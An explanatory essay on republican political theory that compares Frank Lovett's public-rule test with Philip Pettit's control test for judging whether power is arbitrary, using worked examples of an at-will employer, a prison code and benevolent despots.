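# Control by Those Affected or Constraint by Public Rules: Two Tests of Non-Arbitrary Power

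## What arbitrary power is and how to describe a power before judging it

Republicanism, in present-day political philosophy, is the view that political freedom consists in not having a master. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led its revival from the 1980s onward, drawing on Roman and early modern sources. Its central term is domination, which means being subject to another agent's arbitrary power, whether or not that agent ever uses it. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, the master of a slave. Republicans take political freedom to be non-domination, the absence of such subjection.

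They have mostly argued against a rival account, freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin defended in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". On Berlin's account, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The two accounts agree about most ordinary cases but disagree about cases where somebody could interfere and doesn't.

### The kindly slaveholder and the lightly governed colony

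Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has worked with Pettit and also disagrees with him, gives the two standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. In the first, a slaveholder has the legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel owner. In the second, a slave studies his master's moods, learns to stay on his good side, and suffers less interference over time. By Berlin's measure, this man becomes freer. Republicans think he becomes safer and more comfortable, which is worth something, but remains exactly as much a slave as before. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

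In the other example, an imperial power rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but for its own reasons it hardly governs them. The colonists revolt, win, and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference, so by the standard of freedom as non-interference they are less free, though few people would describe a successful war of independence that way. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that a parliament that can compel the American colonists to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last.

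Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, uses one of Berlin's own arguments against him. Thomas Hobbes had held that only an obstacle to what a person wants takes away freedom. Berlin saw that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, and concluded that every door must be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that if someone else can shut any of the open doors at will, the person who walks through one does so by permission. So, for Pettit, a slave can't free himself by charming his master, any more than a prisoner can by learning to like his cell.

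Critics since William Paley in 1785 have replied that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference, because what people want is a low chance of interference, now and later. Lovett answers that there are several ways to lower that chance, and that republicans care which one is used. One way is to improve the master's character, as the old advice books for princes tried to do, but republicans want to reduce the power that makes him a master.

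Another objection is that the mere capacity to interfere with others is too common to be an injustice. Christopher McCammon collects versions of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Marilyn Friedman points to the strong, the persuasive, and people who care for the frail, all of whom could do harm but mostly never will. She would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Victoria Costa replies that, on that view, a wife who escapes her husband's interference by ingratiation or avoidance would not be dominated. Costa's reply seems right, and it counts heavily against Friedman's proposal. Friedman's worry needs a different answer, which is that a strong neighbour whom the police would arrest does not have the power to hit people at will.

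Ian Shapiro's playground bully is a harder case. He could beat any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats only the black ones. Does he dominate the white children just as much? Domination is not meant to account for everything wrong in the case, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes two grounds for concern about possible interference, its probability and the fact that somebody has the power to interfere. The white children have only the second ground for concern, while the black children have both, since they are very likely to be beaten.

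### What "arbitrary" means

Arbitrary power doesn't have to be random or unreasoned, even though that is what "arbitrary" means in ordinary English. A slave who can predict everything his master will do is still subject to arbitrary power, because his predictions don't limit what the master may do.

Discretionary power is not always arbitrary, either. The United States Congress gives the central bank, the Federal Reserve, wide discretion over how to pursue its goals. Lovett says this takes away nobody's freedom as long as the agency must answer to a commonly known understanding of what its goals are and what means it may use. He is already relying on his own theory here. Someone who sides with Pettit could agree that nobody loses freedom, but on the grounds that citizens elect Congress, which set the goals and can change them.

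A third misreading is that "arbitrary" means "unjust". McCammon's opening description of domination, as "a kind of unconstrained, unjust power", could encourage it, though he goes on to separate the two ideas. Pettit says explicitly that the word is descriptive and means something like "unchecked". He distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which republicans object to, from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" would already be a judgement on the act. Lovett agrees, because a definition that included justice would turn the theory of freedom into a theory of everything good. So knowing whether a power is arbitrary doesn't settle whether it is a good one or is used well.

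Power to interfere with another's choices is arbitrary when it is not suitably constrained. Republicans have offered three accounts of suitable constraint. Under Lovett's rule test, power is non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals known to all concerned reliably constrain it. Under the control test in Pettit's later work, power is non-arbitrary to the extent that those subject to it control it, directly or through a system they share equally. Under the interest test, power is non-arbitrary to the extent that something forces it to track the interests of those subject to it.

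Lovett and Pettit agree that power must be constrained and that the holder's good intentions are not a constraint. Lovett thinks a public rule can be enough, whoever wrote it, while Pettit thinks the people subject to the power must have some control over it. The examples of the slaveholder and the colony cannot decide between these views. Each case fails both tests, because neither the master nor the empire is bound by rules or answers to the people beneath them.

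The labels for these views vary between sources. In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), Lovett presented his view as procedural, in opposition to a substantive one, and named Pettit as an opponent. In his encyclopedia entry, he lists only two answers, his own and a "democratic" one, and says that Pettit's move from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" was no real change of view. Samuel Arnold and John Harris, in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), count three answers. They find the interest test in Pettit's early work, treat the control test as a later departure, and think his earlier view was right. Pettit himself speaks of "significant clarification and development" since 1997, which is consistent with both readings. Regardless of who held it and when, the interest test is distinct from the other tests and can give different verdicts.

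### The description a verdict needs

Applying any of the three tests to a power requires first describing who holds it, over whom and over which choices, how well the constraints on it would hold if the holder's wishes changed, and who can rewrite those constraints. The tests can't be applied to "the police" or "the market" without such a description.

On the standard republican view, the holder of power must be an agent. Pettit counts as an agent any system that can reliably bring about a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. This includes individuals, companies, councils and states, as well as looser teams such as a crew of lifeguards with a ready plan for each kind of emergency. The holder must also know that it has the means to interfere, because an agent cannot use means it is unaware of.

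Without these conditions, the theory would imply that nobody could ever be free, because any handful of strangers could in principle gang up on anyone. Pettit and Lovett avoid this by holding that people who merely might combine are not yet an agent. But if each customer in a café full of hostile racists knows that the others would back him in ordering a newcomer out, the group already has the power to do so, without having to meet and agree on it.

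Other republicans think the agency condition leaves out too much. Alex Gourevitch revives a nineteenth-century labour argument about the worker who has not yet taken a job. No boss has power over her today, but she owns no land or tools and cannot live without finding a boss, so the structure of ownership itself seems to restrict her freedom. McCammon mentions a newer case, warehouses in which an algorithm assigns work, cuts hours and fires staff, who have nobody to argue with. The standard reply is that structures make it possible for agents to dominate, but do not themselves dominate anyone. On this view, the dominating agent in the warehouse is the firm that installed the software and could switch it off. The reply is less satisfying for the jobless worker, though Pettit allows her a complaint that she can address to the state, which is able to put the matter right even if it is not her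 master. The standard view is useful for describing a power because it requires whoever complains to say whose power it is.

The subjects in the relation must also be agents. They need not know of their position, so someone who learns years later that an official could have ruined him at any moment was dominated all along. According to Lovett, in *The Well-Ordered Republic*, consent does not remove domination either. But it does matter how easily the subject can leave. In earlier work, Lovett included dependence in the definition of domination, reasoning that a person who can easily leave is barely in anyone's power.

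A description of a power should also cover the choices it affects. On Pettit's account, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving or manipulating the chooser about it, or credibly threatening any of these. Some choices matter far more than others. A stranger who can take the last seat in a café has power over somebody's options, but that power is no cause for concern. Pettit therefore gives priority to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to function in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and changing jobs. A person has enough protection in these when she can look others in the eye without their power over her giving her good reason for fear or deference. In *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025), he objects that Lovett attends too exclusively to the freedom of choices and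 too little to the freedom of persons. A description can serve both Pettit and Lovett if it includes the choices affected and how much they matter.

Robustness is the part people most often get wrong. A constraint is robust to the extent that it would still hold if circumstances changed, above all if the power holder came to want something else. We can test this by imagining that the laws, the courts and the neighbours stay the same while the holder changes his mind, and asking what would stop him. If nothing would, his present kindness is no constraint. Niko Kolodny objects that republicans worry about mere possibilities. Pettit replies that the possibility of an existing agent interfering is different from the possibility that such an agent might one day appear, and that only in the first case does anyone hold power now. Nor does Pettit require perfect protection. Social norms or the prospect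 of being shunned may be enough, without legal constraints, to keep the rich from using some of their powers.

A description of a power is incomplete unless it includes who holds rule-making power, which is the power to write, change or suspend the rules that bind a power-holder, as distinct from power used under those rules. Pettit separates the two when he discusses the state. A government that can single out individuals and treat them as it likes has one sort of arbitrary power. If a constitution takes that away and makes the government apply every law uniformly, the government may still be free to impose whatever uniform laws it wishes, which is another sort of arbitrary power. Lovett also sees this problem, and writes that a system of rules that changes daily is no better than no rules.

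Pettit lists five ways in which domination of a single choice can vary in degree: how congenial the holder finds intrusion, whether the power is a passing opportunity or a lasting advantage, whether the holder uses it, how severe the available interference is, and how many drawbacks or dangers interfering would have for the holder. The first is puzzling because McCammon quotes Pettit's 2012 book as saying that only external checks reduce domination, short of an inner block as disabling as a deep neurosis. The two passages are consistent if finding intrusion uncongenial means being nearly incapable of it. On a looser reading, a squeamish master would dominate slightly less than a callous one, which would undermine the point of the kindly slaveholder example. It is safer to give the holder's temperament no weight unless it makes interference impossible for him.

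### An employer who may dismiss at will

Pettit uses the case of a company that can legally dismiss any employee at any time for any reason. In one version, the employer could fire someone for speaking for or against the government but in fact lets everyone talk freely at election time.

The holder is the company, a corporate agent. The supervisor who would sign the letter may have little power of her own if the directors can overrule her. The subject is the employee, even if he signed the contract willingly. How much he is in the company's power depends partly on whether he could find an equally good job next week. A machinist in a town with one factory is much more in the company's power than an engineer with three job offers, although the same law governs both.

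Political speech, plainly a basic liberty, is one of the choices at stake. The power of dismissal replaces the option of speaking with a worse one, speaking and losing one's wages, rather than removing it. The same power affects other choices, such as whether to join a union or refuse an unsafe order. Each needs its own entry, because a law might protect one and not the others.

If the company came to object to political talk and nothing else changed, no court would stop the dismissal under this law. The company might lose some reputation and would have to train a replacement. These consequences limit its power somewhat, and more so in a tight labour market, but they would not protect an employee the company was keen to dismiss. He speaks freely this year because the company is willing to let him.

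The company might also publish a handbook promising a warning and a hearing before any dismissal. If it can withdraw the handbook on Monday and dismiss an employee on Tuesday, it holds the rule-making power too, and the promise constrains it only as long as it chooses. A statute that allowed dismissal only for listed causes, enforced by a tribunal, would be different because the company could not repeal it. On Lovett's test, the company's power would then be less arbitrary to the extent that the tribunal enforced the statute, whoever had written it. On Pettit's test, we would also need to know what share of control the employees had over the arrangement, as voters or through a union.

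## Judging a power by its public rules

Lovett holds that power dominates unless it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned (quoted by McCammon in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He first worked out this rule test in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) and defended his reading of "arbitrary" in a 2012 article.

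### The parts of the definition

The constraint can be a rule, a procedure or a goal. A rule forbids or requires an act, such as dismissing someone for joining a union. A procedure sets the steps the power holder must take first, such as giving notice and hearing the other side. A goal sets what the holder must aim at and leaves the means open, within limits. Lovett has to include goals because, as he argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no set of explicit rules could cover every case, so courts and agencies will always have some discretion. If only detailed rules counted, every judge and benefits officer would dominate the public. But a goal is the easiest constraint to get around, since a holder can describe almost anything as a means to it.

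The constraint must be effective, meaning that it changes what the holder can do. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, reports Lovett's view that if a state prohibits slavery but a former owner still has enough power to keep her former slave under her control, their relationship is basically unchanged. An effective constraint doesn't have to make interference physically impossible, though. In the case of the strong neighbour, the prospect of arrest was enough. The constraint must also come from outside the holder. Lovett denied in 2010 that self-regulation by the powerful could even reduce domination, and Blunt describes him and Christian List as requiring impartial external rules.

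A reliable constraint must be robust, but no constraint survives every change in circumstances. A labour tribunal would not survive an invasion, but that does not mean employers already dominate their staff. The constraint needs to survive changes that could plausibly happen and that would tempt or help the holder of power to evade it. For example, he might come to dislike someone, his party might win an election, or the inspector who monitors him might retire. If the constraint depends entirely on that one inspector, it is effective today but unreliable.

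Something is common knowledge, in the technical sense, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A rule can be published without being common knowledge. Suppose the guards and prisoners in a prison have all read a rule limiting searches, but the guards think the prisoners haven't. A guard who wants to break the rule will expect to get away with it, and a prisoner who guesses that the guard expects this will not object. The rule then does little to restrain the guard, even though both of them know it.

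### What Lovett changed in 2022

In *The Well-Ordered Republic*, Lovett dropped the word "arbitrary" and defined someone's choice as dominated to the extent that another agent "has the uncontrolled ability to intentionally frustrate that choice". In a 2024 review of the book, Sarah-Lea Effert endorses his two reasons for dropping the word. It invites the misreadings already described, and it draws attention to what the powerful do, when the complaint is about what they could do. Lovett also dropped the requirement that power be unequal, because of Andreas Schmidt's example of two evenly matched gunslingers, either of whom could end all the other's choices by killing him.

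Lovett's most important change to the rule test broadens what can serve as a constraint. He now writes that "any sort of public constraint" on the ability to frustrate other people's choices "might count as suitable". The rules, procedures and goals that qualified in 2010 still do, and so, presumably, does a well-known custom, or a union that everyone expects to strike if the company sacks a member unfairly. Private constraints still don't qualify, even when they are effective. A prisoner who has a compromising photograph of the governor may restrain him, but nobody else knows about it, and the restraint ends if the prisoner loses the photograph.

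A test this wide needs a way to tell when a constraint is strong enough. Lovett uses the ignorability test, which he developed with the political scientist Sean Ingham. To apply it, we imagine the types of person who might hold the power, from one who takes no interest in what his subjects do to one who would like to frustrate all their choices. A constraint is strong enough when everyone can ignore the types who would interfere despite it. In Lovett's example, an employer in a society where husbands decide whether their wives may take a job has to find out what sort of husband an applicant has. Where women decide for themselves, some husbands may still want to stop them, but employers needn't take that into account. Lovett treats ignorability as an indicator of adequate control, not as its definition.

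Critics have replied that Ingham and Lovett fail to distinguish ignorability from a low probability of interference, which is the idea republicans wanted to get away from. The worry is real when a master's kindness is beyond doubt, because his neighbours can ignore the cruel types too. Lovett can answer that the cruel types are ignorable in this case because of the master's character, which isn't a public constraint. That answer works, but it means that ignorability can't settle a case by itself. Someone using it must also ask why people feel able to ignore the cruel types.

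### Why the test leaves out democracy and justice

Lovett deliberately does not require that the people under a power help make the rules, or that the rules be fair. If non-arbitrary power meant power under democratic control, democracy would protect people from domination by their government by definition, and nobody would need to examine an actual democracy to find out whether it does. Lovett allows that democracy may well be the best protection, but he thinks this has to be argued for. His reason is weaker than it looks, because a supporter of the control test still has to find out whether elections in fact give people control, and they might not.

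Cases of partial reform give a better reason for Lovett's test. McCammon describes a society that lets A harass B however he likes, and then introduces a well-known and reliably enforced rule that A may put B in the stocks but may not whip him. B had no say in the rule, and the stocks are still an injustice. But A no longer decides alone what happens to B, and a theory of domination should account for that difference. If we considered only whether B had a share in control, we would miss it, because he had none before or after the reform. Lovett applied this reasoning even to a dominant group that writes its own privileges into law, and there other republicans disagree with him.

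Lovett himself describes a drawback of leaving justice out. He imagines a community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always by well-known and non-arbitrary rules. Nobody there is subject to someone else's whim, yet most of us would hate to live there. He concludes that we must place some independent value on non-interference. In his 2023 review of Lovett, Eric MacGilvray also points to several places where Lovett lets other values outweigh non-domination, for instance in parenting.

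### Six questions to ask of a power

Someone applying the test starts from a description of the power and asks six questions about it. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones pointless.

1. What rule limits the power? Look for a rule, a procedure, a stated goal or a settled custom, and write down what it stops the holder from doing. Paul Gowder's requirement for officials, in *Rule of Law*, is that the rule exist before they act and be reasonably specific.
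2. Who knows about it? The holder and the subjects should know it, as should anyone whose help the subjects would need, and they should know that the others know. Gowder also wants officials to explain, on reasonable demand, how they applied the rule. Asking for such an explanation is a good way to find out whether they know it.
3. Who enforces it? Find out who appoints, pays and can dismiss the enforcers, and whether a subject can bring a case without the holder's permission.
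4. What happens when the holder breaks it? Look at past breaches if there are any. An apology six years later is not much of a constraint.
5. What discretion remains? List what the holder may still do for any reason or none, including any other powers that would serve the same purpose.
6. Who may change the rule, how quickly, and with how much notice? If the holder can change it at will, good answers to the other questions are worth little.

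A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, clear drafting and wide publicity don't compensate for a lack of enforcement. Whether a power is arbitrary is a matter of degree, and each choice made under it needs a separate verdict.

### A prison that publishes its punishments

Suppose a prison governor may punish any prisoner for anything he regards as misconduct, with any penalty from a cancelled visit to two months in solitary confinement. He is fair-minded and seldom punishes anyone, but the prisoners still watch his moods and hesitate to complain about the food. Lovett counts insecurity and the effort to stay in favour among the harms of even benevolent domination.

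The legislature then replaces this discretion with a published code, without consulting the prisoners. The code lists thirty offences, sets a maximum penalty for each, and requires a written charge within two days and a hearing before a court-appointed adjudicator.

The rule covers punishment for misconduct and is easy to find. Every prisoner gets a copy on arrival, and someone reads it aloud to those who can't read, so the guards can't rely on prisoners not knowing it. The adjudicator enforces the rule. Her job doesn't depend on the governor, and prisoners can write to her without the letter going through his office. When she finds a breach, she can cancel the penalty and restore lost visits. If she cancelled forty of three hundred penalties last year, that would be better evidence of enforcement than if she had cancelled none, because an adjudicator who never rules against the prison would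 also cancel none.

The guards and the governor keep more discretion than one would expect from reading the code. Guards still choose whom to report, and the governor still assigns cells, jobs and transfers as he sees fit. If he can move a prisoner who complains to a wing with no work and few visits, he still has much of his old power. Only the legislature can amend the code, and it must give a month's notice.

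So the governor's power to punish is now much less arbitrary, but his power over cells, jobs and transfers is as arbitrary as before. A single verdict on "the governor's power" would hide this difference and the obvious next reform, which is to bring transfers under the code.

On Lovett's account, even a harsh code would leave the prisoners less in the governor's power than before. Suppose the code set two months in solitary for swearing at a guard. Many prisoners would then prefer the old system, and they might be right, given how mild the governor was. The harsh code is wrong because it is cruel, and the legislature is to blame for that. Whether the legislature has arbitrary power over the prisoners is a separate question.

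### Common mistakes

Most mistakes with the rule test come from reading a document and checking nothing else. A prison may have an internal manual, for instance, that the guards follow faithfully and the prisoners have never seen. Because the guards' behaviour is regular, an observant prisoner may learn to predict it, as a slave may learn his master's habits. But he can't cite the manual when a guard departs from it, or even tell whether the guard has done so.

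Unenforced rules can increase arbitrary power instead of limiting it. If the prison code makes it an offence to have an untidy cell, and every cell is slightly untidy, the guards can report whomever they like. Lovett lists legal uncertainty and prosecutorial discretion among the ways criminal law can itself threaten freedom. He sees a similar danger in public welfare, where officials may hand out benefits arbitrarily. That is one argument for an unconditional basic income, which would leave officials very little to decide.

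A goal can be too vague to constrain anyone. In 1946 the premier of Quebec, Maurice Duplessis, got the province's liquor commission to cancel the licence of Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner who had been posting bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. The statute let the commission cancel licences at its discretion. *Witnessing Arbitrariness* (Liston, 2010) begins with the reply of Justice Ivan Rand of the Supreme Court of Canada that in such regulation there is "no such thing as absolute and untrammelled discretion". Rand meant that a statute's purpose limits officials even when its wording gives them discretion. The purpose of liquor licensing was definite enough to rule out punishing a man for posting bail, but "good order" in a prison may not rule out much. A useful check is to name something the holder of the power might want to do that the goal would forbid, and then someone other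 than the holder who would say so.

A rule that the holder can rewrite overnight has the same weakness as the company's handbook. It is worth checking how often the rules have changed and whether any change affected only one person.

Enforcers who answer to the holder are harder to spot, because on paper they may belong to an independent body. One can ask what would happen to an adjudicator who ruled against the governor three times in a row. If he could cut her budget or end her contract, he is in effect enforcing the code against himself. Enforcers can also be independent of the holder but share his prejudices, as when a jury that despises the prisoners sides with the governor without being told to. Effert draws on historical work by Melvin Rogers and Alex Gourevitch about black and labour republicans in the United States, who saw that dominated people can't rely on the law while the political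 culture around it is itself dominating.

The holder's manner can mislead too. Ahmed (2024), in *Arbitrary Power*, argues that Western writers have long understood arbitrary power through a caricature of the tyrant, modelled on the Persian emperor Xerxes and later on the Ottoman sultan. This tyrant is greedy for power and respects no law. An assessor who pictures him will look for arrogance and whim, and may approve a courteous official whom nothing restrains. On the rule test, a rude governor under an enforced code does better than the fair-minded governor did without one.

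### The rule of law

Lovett says that his view roughly equates republican freedom with the traditional idea of the rule of law, if we extend that idea considerably. Gerald Postema, whose book on the subject Tamanaha (2024) reviews, similarly holds that the rule of law aims to secure people against the arbitrary exercise of power, and that law is especially good at doing this. Lovett extends the idea partly by applying it to private power. His "empire of law" principle requires law to control coercion by ordinary citizens as well as by officials.

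Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, told the story of a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Lucy lists the eight corresponding requirements. Laws must be general, published, not retroactive, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials' actions must match them. Rules that are secret, vague or changed daily fail both these requirements and Lovett's test. But Fuller was asking what it takes to make law at all, and Lovett is asking whether one person is at another's mercy, so the two tests can give different results. A well-known and enforced order that forbids one named guard to enter one named cell isn't general, but it still constrains that guard. Fuller also has no separate requirement that enforcers be independent of the ruler, which matters a great deal in the prison example.

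Friedrich Hayek, the economist and political theorist, is closer to Lovett on the meaning of "arbitrary". He called action arbitrary when a particular will, whether one person's or a majority's, determines it without the restraint of a general rule. Lovett agrees that a vote doesn't make a power non-arbitrary. But Hayek distrusted officials who choose their own means of pursuing set goals, while Lovett can accept them, as he does with the Federal Reserve.

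### Who constrains the rule-maker?

The sixth question raises a difficulty for the whole test. The code binds the governor, but the legislature can repeal the code, and even if a constitution binds the legislature, somebody can amend the constitution. Either this goes on forever or it ends with someone whom no rule binds and who therefore seems to have arbitrary power over everyone. Every state that has ever existed would then fail the test. Effert reports that Lovett regards changes in the law over time as the "most vexed" problem in republican theory.

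Rule-making power is usually less dangerous than the power it regulates. A legislature that must pass general laws, by a public procedure and with a month's notice, can't easily punish one prisoner for complaining about the food. But these procedures do little to limit what the laws contain.

Another part of the answer depends on Lovett's widened test. If any public constraint may count, the last one need not be a rule that someone wrote. Lovett says, in discussing judicial review, that the background political culture keeps some kinds of legislation from being considered. Nobody can repeal a culture by a vote, so the regress can stop there. Effert replies that this makes the protection of law depend on the political culture, when the radical republicans she cites had good reason not to trust theirs. Her reply is strong, because a legislature with decent habits improves on the kindly slaveholder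 only in degree, in that its habits are public and don't depend on one man's temper.

Lovett's best answer concedes most of the objection. Ingham and Lovett (2022), in *Domination and democratic legislation*, argue that legislative authority always creates a new site of domination, even when it is democratic. Pettit thinks that a people with equal shares in control need not be dominated by its legislature. Lovett disagrees, because even under perfect equality a majority can change the law and frustrate the choices of the rest. Ingham and Lovett defend the comparative claim that democratic procedures minimise how much citizens are dominated, subject to the constraint that everyone is equally free. They prove this claim within a simple model. The constraint matters because without it one could presumably protect some citizens more by giving them a veto over the others.

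Lovett adds that some domination by a legislature can be worth accepting. A society that could never change its laws could not respond when employers or landlords found new ways to dominate people. Under the right conditions, especially inclusive participation, the power to change laws can prevent more domination than it creates.

This is a good answer, and it supplies the kind of argument for democracy that Lovett had said was needed. It also means that no state fully passes the rule test, so anyone using the test should count the legislature's power as remaining domination and ask how much of it there is. In the prison there may be quite a lot, because Ingham and Lovett's result is about procedures that make everyone equally free, and in many countries prisoners can't vote.

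## Judging a power by the control of those subject to it

Under the rule test, whoever can change the last rule keeps some power that no rule limits. Pettit's control test addresses this remaining power because it judges a power by whether the people subject to it help direct it. He introduces the idea with cases so small that nobody would think to write a rule for them.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. One evening he asks for it at once, and the friend refuses. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit tells a similar story about a traveller who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad. She leaves her passport with a friend and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When she asks for it on a Friday, he refuses,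 and she stays at home.

Both friends interfere by taking away an option that the other person wants at that moment, so on Berlin's account they make that person less free. Pettit denies that they dominate anyone, because each acts on terms set by the person under his power.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, sets out Pettit's view before attacking it, and adds that the friend's reasons matter. If the friend waits out the twenty-four hours from spite, or because he thinks sobriety would do the drinker good, he dominates the drinker. But motive can't be quite the right test, since a friend may follow the instruction and also enjoy the drinker's annoyance. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, gives a better condition, that the drinker can make sure the friend doesn't interfere in any other way. A migrant domestic worker may give her passport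 to her employer for safekeeping as willingly as the traveller did. But if she knows nobody in the country and is afraid of the police, she can't make the employer return it, and she is in the employer's power.

The traveller controls the terms on which her friend may refuse her, and this Friday the terms go against her. She cannot veto the refusal itself. If she could, she would do so every Friday, and the arrangement would be useless. Pettit's whole account of the state depends on this difference between setting the terms of a power and blocking particular uses of it.

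### From interests to control

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit described non-arbitrary interference as interference "forced to track the interests and ideas of the person suffering the interference". By 2012 he was writing about "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary" interference. Moen reports two reasons for the change. The first, which separates Pettit from Lovett, is that people often call an action arbitrary when it breaks an established rule, but an established rule can itself go against the interests of the people it binds. The second is that people often misread "arbitrary" as "unjust".

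Pettit's old wording also required some control, since something had to force the power to track people's interests, but it didn't specify who had to do the forcing. A strict court might force a trustee to serve an heir's interests without consulting the heir, and under the old wording that could be enough. Under the new wording, the heir must have some part in the control. Arnold and Harris think Pettit should have kept the old wording.

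Pettit now thinks that a state under the equal control of its citizens could hardly fail to deliver some benefits, but that the control, not the benefits, makes its power legitimate. Some republicans disagree with him. Lovett and Pettit (2019) describe the disagreement in *Preserving Republican Freedom* without settling it. Some republicans think the person subject to power must exercise the control, directly or indirectly, while others would accept control by her allies or by well-designed laws.

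Control in Pettit's sense combines influence with direction. As Simpson summarizes it, a person controls a power over her if its holder can use it only in a direction she has the influence to determine. A heckler who makes a minister lose his place influences the speech without directing it. A citizen whose opinions happen to match the government's gets the direction she wants without influencing it, and she can do nothing if the government changes its policy.

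When the power belongs to a state, Pettit asks for control that is individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Control is individualised if each citizen has an equal share in it. Control by "the people" as a body isn't enough, because a people that governs itself can still oppress some of its members. Control is unconditioned if the citizens' influence doesn't depend on the government's willingness to accept it. A government that holds elections only as long as it likes the results is, in Pettit's phrase, "a law to itself". The citizens' readiness to resist, through protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution, must be what stops it from cancelling them. Control is efficacious if it leaves the government so little discretion that a citizen who loses has no reason to attribute her loss to someone else's will.

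### Despots with good intentions

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit asks what could morally justify a state's monopoly of power over its citizens, by whom he means able-minded adults who are more or less permanent residents. One answer is that the state does them good. Pettit responds with the example of a benevolent despot who gives his subjects a just and efficient system of law. They still depend on his will in two ways, because he must be willing to keep the law that defines their liberties and to let each of them benefit from it like everyone else.

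The American colonists had something like this complaint in 1766. The British Parliament listened to them and repealed the Stamp Act, but in the Declaratory Act it claimed "full power and authority to make laws and statutes" binding them. Although the colonists had got the repeal they asked for, this claim enraged them, and Pettit thinks they had good reason. He uses the same argument against several modern theories. A state might judge questions of fact and value reliably, pick its rulers fairly by lottery, or govern in a way that one could justify to any reasonable citizen. He thinks none of these is enough by itself, because a despot could do the same.

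A virtuous despot is harder to dismiss than a merely benevolent one. Daniel Bell has defended an idealised version of the Chinese system, in which officials rise by proving their ability and impartiality. A benevolent ruler may be kind because he wants to be remembered well, and may stop when he no longer cares about that. A virtuous ruler would stay kind even when it was inconvenient, so his subjects would have somewhat robust protection. Pettit answers that anyone's virtue can be corrupted or fail through an occasional weakness of will, and that the subjects would still depend on the ruler staying virtuous.

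As it stands, this argument proves too much, because judges can be corrupted too. The mere possibility of failure therefore can't condemn the virtuous despot. Pettit also needs the point that the despot's subjects can do nothing about his virtue. If it fades, they can't restore it or remove him, whereas citizens with some control over their institutions can replace a corrupt judge.

Pettit considers whether a state could do without a will altogether if it were run by a robot with no will of its own, built to do whatever the citizens might wish. He doubts that any design could keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. Even if one could, somebody would have to decide whether to install the robot and whether to keep it. Unless later generations could reopen that decision, they would live under terms of government set by the will of whoever installed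 it.

The state can have a will of its own even when each official is bound by law. A judge who says that the law leaves her no choice about a sentence may be telling the truth, because she would lose her position if she refused to apply it. If so, she doesn't dominate the prisoner. But Pettit treats the state as an agent in its own right, so it may dominate people through officials who have no such power themselves.

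### Why consent and command are not enough

If the state has a will, citizens might escape domination by consenting to it. The purest form of this theory requires everyone to agree to every law, but no real state could work if each citizen had a veto. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau required unanimity only once, on a procedure for making laws. Pettit thinks that is just as unrealistic, and it wouldn't be enough anyway, because agreeing to enter a relationship doesn't protect anyone from domination within it. A foreigner who more or less voluntarily sold himself into slavery to live in ancient Rome was still a slave.

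Continuing consent seems better, but it isn't enough to make citizens free. If they could leave whenever they liked, those who stayed would do so by choice, as workers might in a market where they could change jobs without loss. But the right to leave one country is of little use without the right to enter another, and states control their borders. Even if every border were open, all the available states might be despotisms, and citizens would still be unfree because they could only choose which master to live under.

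The other familiar theory is that the people should command the state as a single body. Rousseau held that under the right conditions a majority vote reveals the general will, so those who are outvoted should conclude that they were mistaken about it. Pettit sees no reason why they should. If a farmer votes against a dam and loses, the result does not show that she wanted the dam. If the people's command of the state is her only protection, the state dominates her and everyone else who does not share the will behind its decisions.

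A majority may also lack a coherent will. Suppose three councillors vote on a bridge. Ada and Ben think it is unsafe, and Ada and Cara think heavy lorries use it. Only Ada thinks both. So a majority holds that the bridge is unsafe and a majority holds that heavy lorries use it, but a majority rejects the claim that heavy lorries use an unsafe bridge. The council would contradict itself if it adopted every majority judgement, even though each councillor is consistent.

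### An equal share in setting the terms

Pettit wants citizens to stand to the state roughly as the traveller stands to her friend, and he admits three differences between the cases.

Unlike the traveller, who set up the arrangement, no citizen set up the state. Pettit replies that the division of the world into states is an irreversible result of history that no one is now imposing on us. The citizen has no complaint about living under some state, but she may have one about how it treats her.

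The friend also has only one passport to look after, while the state has power over millions of people, so a citizen can't expect the state to protect her interests regardless of what that does to everyone else. Pettit thinks she can't reasonably resent this, because others have the same interest in constraining the state. If she demanded more control than they have, she would be seeking the kind of power over them that she objects to in the state. Each citizen should therefore have an equal share of control.

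The last and most serious difference is that the traveller chose the terms, whereas citizens will never all agree on terms. Pettit therefore requires only that everyone have equal access to the system of influence that produces the constraints, and that the constraints be ones that everyone prepared to live with others as equals is ready to accept.

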